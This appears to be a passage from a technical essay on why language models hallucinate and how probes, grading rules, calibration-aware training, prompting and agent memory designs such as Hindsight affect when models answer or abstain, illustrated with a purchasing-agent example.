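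$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero if blocking the subject changes nothing, and it reaches its maximum if $P$ and $Q$ have no possible tokens in common. The threshold is the average JS for the model's correct answers. A wrong answer with a JS above the threshold is an *associated hallucination*, and any other wrong answer is an *unassociated hallucination*.

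"Obama was born in Chicago" is an example of an associated hallucination. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often appear together in training text. Cheang and colleagues contrast this with "Obama studied in Chicago", which they count as correct. "Obama taught in Chicago" would be a better example, because he taught law there but studied elsewhere. The same association would then lead to a true statement about where he taught and a false one about where he was born. Their example of an unassociated hallucination uses an obscure name, Brenda Johnston, for which a model might guess "Portland" without drawing on anything it had learned about her.

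LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 questions correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The researchers tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The first three in the table are probes that read activations or attention weights.

| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
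| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probability of the answer was no better than chance at detecting associated errors. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and much less whether the recalled answer is true.

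This contrast comes partly from the definitions. The researchers sorted errors by how much blocking attention to the subject mattered, so that attention was bound to separate unassociated errors well. They acknowledge this and point to separate evidence from other activations. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. It is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and low reliance on the subject does not always mean that the model is guessing. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about whether associated answers are true, though too little to rely on.

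Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, but they were much more common for well-known subjects. In the least popular third of the scale, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the shares were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. Testing a warning system mostly on obscure subjects would therefore overstate how well it works for people who ask about well-known ones.

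Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline some questions, ran into the same difficulty. The researchers trained one version of LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. Another version, trained on associated errors, did little better on new questions of that kind, refusing only 33%.

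### The choice to answer or abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that have no answer or whose supplied text lacks the necessary information. They argue that models often have an internal signal that such a question is unanswerable but fail to act on it. If so, the resulting hallucination would be a failure of control, not of knowledge.

They measure a model's preference just before it writes its first token. At that point each possible token has a raw score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. The researchers collected tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among answering tokens minus the highest among abstaining tokens:

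$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B's leading answering token was about 26 times as probable as its leading abstaining token, a margin of +3.25 ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$), and the model answered. The sign of the margin matched what models went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of questions, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

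To find where this preference comes from, Nguyen and colleagues rely on the margin being approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. They gave every component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this first with added pressure to open every gate, then with added pressure to close it. A component counted as promoting answers if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of components met either test. Those that promote answers tend to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering.

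The interventions support part of this account. Moderately amplifying the abstention components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it worked much like raising the threshold for answering. Unexpectedly, removing the components that supposedly promote answers made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. It also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, which makes "answer-promoting" too simple a label.

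The 27% alone does not show a failure of control either, because the model may answer some unanswerable questions when its signal about them is wrong. With an AUROC of 0.811, the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap. Better evidence of a control failure comes from a small neural network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It reached an AUROC of 0.864 and made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The separate contributions therefore contain information that the model loses when it adds them up. The gain carried over to new sets of questions and to two larger models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

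Most of that gain, though, came from fewer refusals of answerable questions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the test questions were unanswerable, as the reported averages imply, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%. At the threshold used, the network reduced needless refusals much more than hallucinations, though a developer could choose a stricter threshold.

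Prompt changes provide simpler evidence for a failure of control. Slobodkin and colleagues told older models what to reply if the passage did not contain the answer. On a test with about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, this instruction raised Flan-T5's F1 score for spotting the unanswerable ones from 37.3% to 91.5%. A model that always abstained would score about 67%. The instruction gave no information about any particular question, so the model must already have been able to tell most answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

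### Why the two findings are compatible

Cheang and colleagues find little sign of truth inside the models, while Nguyen and colleagues find a useful sign of ignorance. The results do not conflict, because the studies test different properties. Nguyen and colleagues test whether a question is answerable, and they exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Cheang and colleagues use only questions that have answers, and their probes test whether the model is about to answer correctly.

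"Where was Obama born?" is answerable, so a perfect answerability signal would favour answering it. The model could then retrieve "Chicago" through a strong association, without anything in its activations clearly marking the answer as false. Recognising Obama's name would not prevent this error, and might weaken the model's default of declining to answer. The Karpathy error looks similar, although nobody has applied Cheang and colleagues' blocking test to it.

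The purchasing agent can make both kinds of mistake with the pallets. If the contract has no return clause, the agent can't answer "How many days do we have?" from the document, and a signal like Nguyen and colleagues' might detect this. If the agent answers from memory instead of from the contract, it may recall the usual "30 days", and an internal signal of strong recall would then support the wrong answer. Lowering the threshold for abstention helps with the missing clause, but a wrongly recalled figure needs to be checked against the contract or another outside source, as Cheang and colleagues also recommend.

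Comparing candidate answers might also catch errors of recall. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads a proposed answer along with the question, whereas Cheang and colleagues' probes read the model's state just before it answers. A model that outputs "Chicago" might still rank "Honolulu" higher if a program supplied both, but neither study tests this on associated errors.

Almost all of these experiments used open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and Cheang and colleagues tested only two models, both on short factual completions. Larger models may separate true from false recall better, or they may just have a larger number of strong associations. A firm that uses a leading closed model cannot check this because it has no access to the activations. With an open model, it can train its own probe, but it would need to test the probe separately on questions with missing information and on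 confident errors about familiar subjects.

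## Why models learn to guess, and training that discourages it

Developers can use probes and thresholds to try to catch a bad guess after the model has made it. They can also try to train models to guess less, but this requires some idea of why models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, makes some false statements likely even if all of that text is true. Later training could remove many of them, but most tests reward guessing.

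### Errors from error-free text

The first part compares writing statements with judging whether they are valid. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect judge every statement it might write. If the training text doesn't contain enough information to make those judgments, the model is likely to make mistakes in writing statements as well as in judging them.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. The language model takes the test as a classifier, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ the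 probability that the model writes an error. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ compares the total probability the model gives the accepted statements with their total probability in the source. It is zero if the two are equal.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. An error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. The classifier rejects a valid statement when the model gives it too little probability. If $\delta$ is small, most of the missing probability must have gone to errors that the classifier also rejects.

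Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the birthday of someone its training text never mentions, and it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the classifier rejects every date. It correctly rejects the errors but also rejects the valid half of the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is ½. It accepts nothing, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost identical to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

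The theorem allows for a model that makes no errors because it always writes "I don't know". Ordinary text seldom says "I don't know" where a birthday belongs, so this model's $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Pre-training works against such a model, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict the text better just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration, but it concerns how well the model matches its training text. A model that never hallucinates may have to be badly calibrated in this sense, but it can still state accurate confidences.

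### Facts seen once

A training text will always leave out some birthdays, and an estimator due to Alan Turing gives a way to work out how many. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a text are of people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further mentions from the same source will be of people the text has not covered. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

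$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the only answer to their question in the training data, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear once, so the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. That figure leaves out the bound's smaller terms. With those terms included and $\delta$ at zero, the bound is only about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

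The proof assumes that each fact has a single wording and that the facts follow no pattern, so knowing one birthday doesn't help predict another. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions come from the same source as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors under real conditions, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

The bound covers only some hallucinations. It is uninformative about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, on publishers' pages and in other people's bibliographies, yet models are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that this is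 because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

One objection is that this kind of theorem is not about truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia. The newer theorem mostly avoids this problem, because $V$ can include true statements that never appear in the source, but it assumes that everything in the source is true.

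The theorem also does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and prints "I don't know" when it finds none would never hallucinate. The argument covers models immediately after pre-training, so it does not explain why later training has not solved the problem.

### A grading rule that rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the purchasing agent has a 5% chance of naming the right customs office, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives it partial credit, but may still score it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

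Developers choose data, methods and models partly by such scores. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place it below o4-mini.

The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and "I don't know" scores zero, then answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. A threshold of $t$ therefore requires a penalty of $L = t/(1-t)$, which the Behavioral Alignment Score also uses. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 2025 preprint incorrectly gives 2, but the *Nature* version has the correct figure. With this penalty, an answer with an 80% chance of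 being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that established benchmarks should adopt this instead of leaving it to specialised hallucination tests. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best at some settings, while one that rarely abstains scores best at others. If the question states the threshold $t$, the best policy at every setting is to answer exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

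They tried this on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using a simple method to reduce hallucinations. The model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. The table shows the average score without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
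| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With a penalty for wrong answers, the check raised every score whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check look worthwhile. Stating the penalty raised all four models' scores even without the check, but they remained overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

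### How much the incentive explains

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole account. It argues that a language model must always generate a continuation, so it can only guess, whatever the reward. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models differ widely in how often they produce it. A narrower version of the objection is correct. A reward can change when a model abstains, but it can't supply information about which answers are wrong, and without that information the model can only abstain more or less often.

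A better objection is that the research doesn't establish how large the effect is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. The SimpleQA test shows which scoring rules would favour a cautious model, but not that accuracy scores made today's models guess too readily. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

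Some developers now measure wrong answers separately from missing ones. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that weighs right and wrong answers equally, as the AA-Omniscience index does. Under this score, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and that threshold is too low for an agent that cancels orders. They also cite OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one but gives no numbers. A published score or ranking doesn't show what reward a company used in training. Evidence about training rewards has to come from experiments that change the training itself.

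### Fine-tuning on refusals

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to discourage guessing by changing the training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the right answer to every question, including many it could not have answered, and so may teach it to always give an answer. Zhang and colleagues first had the model answer all the training questions. They then added "I am sure" after the reference answer where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on these examples.

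They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, using factual questions from ParaRel and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Their main measure, average precision, is high when a model's most confident answers are right. On the subjects used in training, the method raised average precision in all six comparisons, though by less than half a point on ParaRel. On new subjects, it raised average precision in four of six. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 64.1 to 77.3 on ParaRel's new subjects, while the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 78.1 to 74.6. Training on five datasets together gave more consistent gains, including on a sixth not used in training.

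Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, which seems too strong for such mixed results. Cheang and colleagues' later refusal training also carried over poorly to confident errors about familiar subjects. The accuracy figures for R-Tuning cover only the questions the model answered, so they can rise even as the model refuses questions it would have answered correctly. R-Tuning's labels are also fixed before fine-tuning, so they go out of date as the model learns.

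### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the answers the model currently gives. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is the grading rule Kalai and colleagues criticise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

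$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

One might worry that a model would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, because its confidence would then be perfect. The expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right shows why it won't:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is $q = p$, because the Brier score is proper. The average reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The log score is also proper, but a log penalty would not work here. An answer with an even chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the reward of zero for a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence.

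Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often lack evidence. The table compares RLCR with the ordinary correctness reward, and with a second model trained to judge the first one's answers.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
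|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward left the model with an ECE of 0.37 and an error rate of 37%. These figures match because a model that claims certainty about every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. An AUROC of 0.5 fits the same pattern. RLCR nearly removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Both versions started from the same model and the same questions, so this is the most direct evidence here that incentives matter. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so RLCR's gain did not come just from asking for more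 reflection.

On the six other datasets, RLCR training halved the model's expected calibration error (ECE), and the model ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the alternatives did. But its ECE was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, was less favourable to RLCR. It lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the second model achieved the same and ranked the answers better. On other subjects, accuracy was 1.6 points lower with RLCR than with the correctness reward. Fine-tuning the model on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR gave the best calibration on those subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but accuracy dropped from 52.5% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of what the model had learned.

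### Rewarding a useful refusal

RLCR always produces an answer and leaves the user to apply a threshold. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model to decline to answer and to explain what is missing. One of their problems is to find $x^2 + y$ given an equation for $x$ but no definition of $y$. A good response is to say "I don't know" and identify $y$ as the missing information.

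They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,600 worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning to pairs of mathematics problems, one with a solution and one without. About 30% of the problems given to the model had no solution. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
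| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

The −1 is there to prevent excessive refusal, which would otherwise be an easy way to collect points on the unanswerable problems. But it also means that a model facing an answerable question does better to guess, however slim its chances. Suppose the model gives a probability $u$ to the question having no answer, and would be right with probability $p$ if it has one. Even if its explanation is sure to be right, declining pays only when

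$$u - (1-u) > (1-u)\,p, \quad\text{or}\quad u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

The threshold lies between ½ and ⅔. The purchasing agent would learn to decline when the contract has no return clause, but it would learn to guess when asked which customs office handles Halden's exports, because that question clearly has an answer.

Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model improved substantially on the original, handled unanswerable questions about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones. Their test set draws on the same collections as the fine-tuning examples, so the two older benchmarks they used, Abstain-QA and SelfAware, are a better check on whether the skill carries over to other data. However, SelfAware doesn't test whether a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge.

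### Confidence claim by claim

A long answer needs a confidence for each claim, and Liu and Wang found that adding a Brier term to the reward did not work well for this. As the model's claims improved, the easiest way to raise the combined reward was to be highly confident about all of them. The training algorithm also compares whole answers to the same question, and these contain different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims the model chose, not how well it judged them.

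They therefore trained the model in three stages. In the first, it learned to list its claims with a confidence for each. In the second, another language model corrected the confidences to match a fact-check, leaving the claims unchanged, and the original model learned to prefer the corrected version. The third stage rewarded accurate claims but did not apply the reward to the words and numbers that express confidence, so the reward could not raise the stated confidence.

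The third-stage reward has a threshold like the one in the grading argument. Each claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6. A claim with probability $p$ of being true adds $p - 0.6$ on average, so including it raises the expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.6. Without the penalty, the model could raise its reward by adding claims of any quality.

On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, the share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. An earlier method, which rewards factual precision, detail and relevance but not accurate confidence, reached 79.4% true claims. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the confidences got slightly worse. ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676, so the model got no better at telling which of its claims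 were wrong. Measured against a longer list of reference facts on a fourth benchmark, the answers lost little coverage.

### Stating the stakes in a prompt

A firm that uses a closed model can't retrain it in any of these ways, but it can describe the incentives in a prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence, told them how many points each outcome would score, and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If $p$ is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, which means $p > 0.7$. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to update the model.

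Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess after each abstention to find out which abstentions were justified. They used PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions. The last column gives every method's score under the announced payoffs. Always abstaining would score 0.40.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Average payoff |
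|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.34 |

I-CALM removed more than half of the model's wrong answers, but also 19% of its right ones. Zong and colleagues treat the plain instruction to say "I don't know" as a case of excessive refusal, because it made the model withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right. Under the payoffs in the prompt, however, the plain instruction did best, and I-CALM did worse than never answering, because only about 65% of the answers given were right and the payoffs require 70%. Whether a refusal is excessive depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized, and under these payoffs the model with I-CALM still answered too often.

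The plain instruction also has an unpredictable effect. With the same wording, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%. I-CALM beat a threshold on stated confidence for both models, and the pattern was similar on a second set of factual questions. Zong and colleagues found that the announced payoff for abstaining had the largest effect of the three ingredients.

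The firm could include the cost of a mistaken cancellation in the purchasing agent's prompt in this way. It should then grade the answers the agent chooses to give and check whether they are right often enough, given that cost. If they aren't, the firm can easily try raising the reward for abstaining before it considers training a model.

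## Storing facts, opinions and confidence in an agent's memory

Training and prompts can make the purchasing agent more cautious when it answers, but in later sessions it will have only its notes. The memory's designer therefore has to decide which doubts to store and how new evidence should change them.

### From a conversation to four stores

Hindsight, described in *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025), is an open-source memory system that aims to keep what an agent has observed separate from what it believes. It divides memories among four stores, shown here with examples adapted from the paper.

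| Store | Contents | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Facts about the outside world | Alice works on Google's AI team | None |
| Experience | What the agent itself did | I recommended Yosemite to Alice | None |
| Opinion | The agent's own judgements | Python is better for data science | 0.85 |
| Observation | Summaries of a person or thing | Alice is an engineer who specialises in machine learning | None |

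A language model extracts two to five facts from each conversation. It works out whom each pronoun refers to, turns phrases such as "last week" into dates, and assigns each fact to a store. The program records both when somebody mentioned the fact and what period it concerns, and links it to other facts about the same people, topics, times or causes. In the background, a model rewrites the summary of a person or thing whenever the facts about it change.

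Hindsight extracts each fact as a short narrative that covers a whole exchange. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob discuss what to call a playlist, and Hindsight stores one paragraph with both people's reasons instead of five separate statements. This preserves the reasoning that connects the claims. But each narrative goes into only one store. If Marta's report of 5 March became a single narrative, what she read on the tracking page, her inference about the closed office, her forecast and her complaint about Halden would all share one label. None of them would have a confidence score if the narrative went into the world store.

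The summaries can also lose doubts. The prompt used to write them requires objective statements and lists "John probably likes his job" as an example to avoid. The rule is meant to keep assumptions out, but a model could also follow it by deleting "probably". The prompt's good examples include a statement that John is "detail-oriented and methodical", which is at least partly a judgement of his character.

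Another prompt collects opinions from the agent's own answers and rewrites them in the first person, as in "I think Alice is more reliable". It forbids wording such as "The speaker thinks". If the agent had told someone that Marta considers Halden unreliable, the opinion store could then contain "I think Halden is unreliable", which presents Marta's view as the agent's own.

### From retrieval to an answer

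To answer a question, Hindsight searches its memories in four ways at once: by meaning, by keywords, by the links between facts, and by date. It combines the four ranked lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{k + r_i(f)}$$

Here $r_i(f)$ is the rank of fact $f$ in list $i$, and $k$ is a small constant such as 60. A list that doesn't contain the fact adds nothing. A fact that comes first in two lists scores 2/61, or 0.033, twice as much as a fact that comes first in only one. A small model then reorders the best candidates, and the program passes on as many as fit within a token limit. None of these steps uses confidence, so an opinion held with confidence 0.2 can rank as high as one held with confidence 0.9.

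In the last step, reflection, a language model writes the answer from the retrieved memories and may form new opinions. Its prompt includes a profile with settings from 1 to 5 for skepticism, literalism and empathy. Another setting, bias strength, runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much the profile should shape opinions. In the paper's example, two agents have the same facts about remote work. The agent with a trusting, empathetic profile concludes that remote work is a net positive, while the one with a skeptical, detached profile concludes that it puts consistent performance at risk.

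The model also gives each opinion a confidence, which Latimer and colleagues define as strength of conviction. Nobody can check whether the confidence in an opinion such as "remote work is good" is calibrated, because no outcome would settle whether the opinion is right. But the prompt defines opinions broadly enough to include any conclusion that goes beyond the facts, so this store could also hold a forecast such as "order 118 will be late", whose confidence the firm can check.

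### What the benchmark scores measure

LongMemEval is a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. In the version Latimer and colleagues used, each history has about 115,000 tokens across roughly 50 sessions. The open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 39.0% of the questions correctly when it received the whole history as plain text, and 83.6% with Hindsight. On questions that combine several sessions, its score rose from 21.1% to 79.7%.

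This is good evidence that the whole system helps a small model find old information. It doesn't show that separating facts from opinions helps, because Hindsight also changes how the model extracts, dates, links and searches for facts, and the published comparisons include no version with a single store. Latimer and colleagues also set all three profile traits to 3 and bias strength to 0.2, because the benchmark measures recall and they did not want strong opinions to form. To test the separation itself, someone would have to compare Hindsight with a version that merges the four stores and changes nothing else, using questions whose answers depend on whether a claim was a report or a guess.

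On questions about facts that had changed, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 84.6%. However, the grading prompt accepts an answer that includes the old information as long as it also gives the new. Such an answer can be acceptable from an assistant in conversation, but an agent has to choose one value before it can act.

### Adding points and multiplying odds

When a new fact arrives, Hindsight looks for opinions about the same people or topics. A language model then decides whether the fact reinforces, weakens or contradicts each opinion, or has no bearing on it. With a step size $a$, the new confidence $c'$ is

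$$c' = \begin{cases} \min(c+a,\ 1) & \text{if the fact reinforces the opinion} \\ \max(c-a,\ 0) & \text{if it weakens the opinion} \\ \max(c-2a,\ 0) & \text{if it contradicts the opinion} \\ c & \text{if it has no bearing} \end{cases}$$

In the paper's example, confidence in the opinion that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science starts at 0.70, rises to 0.85 and then falls to 0.55. These numbers fit a step of 0.15, with one supporting fact and one contradiction. The model also rewords the opinion to say that Python is strong but has trade-offs. The evidence against "the best" supports this milder claim, so lowering the confidence makes little sense. When a program rewrites a claim, it needs to assess the confidence from scratch.

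Bayes' rule gives a standard for comparison. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and new evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

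Suppose the purchasing agent has 0.70 confidence that order 118 will be late. The carrier then reports that the lorry left a day behind schedule, which is three times as likely if the order will be late as if it will be on time. A colleague forwards the same report. Finally, the tracking page shows the lorry near the warehouse, which is nine times as likely if the order will be on time.

The odds start at 0.70/0.30, or 7/3. The carrier's report multiplies them by 3, giving 7, or a probability of 0.875. The forwarded copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it was just as likely to arrive whether or not the order will be late. The tracking page multiplies the odds by 1/9, giving 7/9, or a probability of 0.44. The table compares these results with those of Hindsight's rule at $a = 0.1$. The last column shows what Bayes' rule would give if the agent mistook the copy for an independent report.

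| Evidence | Hindsight's rule | Bayes, copy recognised | Bayes, copy treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Carrier's report | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Forwarded copy | 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.95 |
| Tracking page | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Hindsight's rule returns the confidence to its starting value of 0.70, because two supporting reports cancel one contradiction. Bayes' rule also gives 0.70 if the copy was a second, independent report. The gap between 0.70 and 0.44 comes entirely from counting one report twice. Bayes' rule does not prevent this double counting unless the agent knows where each report came from. Provenance is the one field of the four on a claim's label that supplies this information.

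Hindsight's language model could avoid the mistake by classifying the copy as irrelevant to the opinion. But the paper defines this step's inputs as the opinion and the new fact. Unless the opinion mentions the carrier, nothing in those inputs shows that the report is a repeat.

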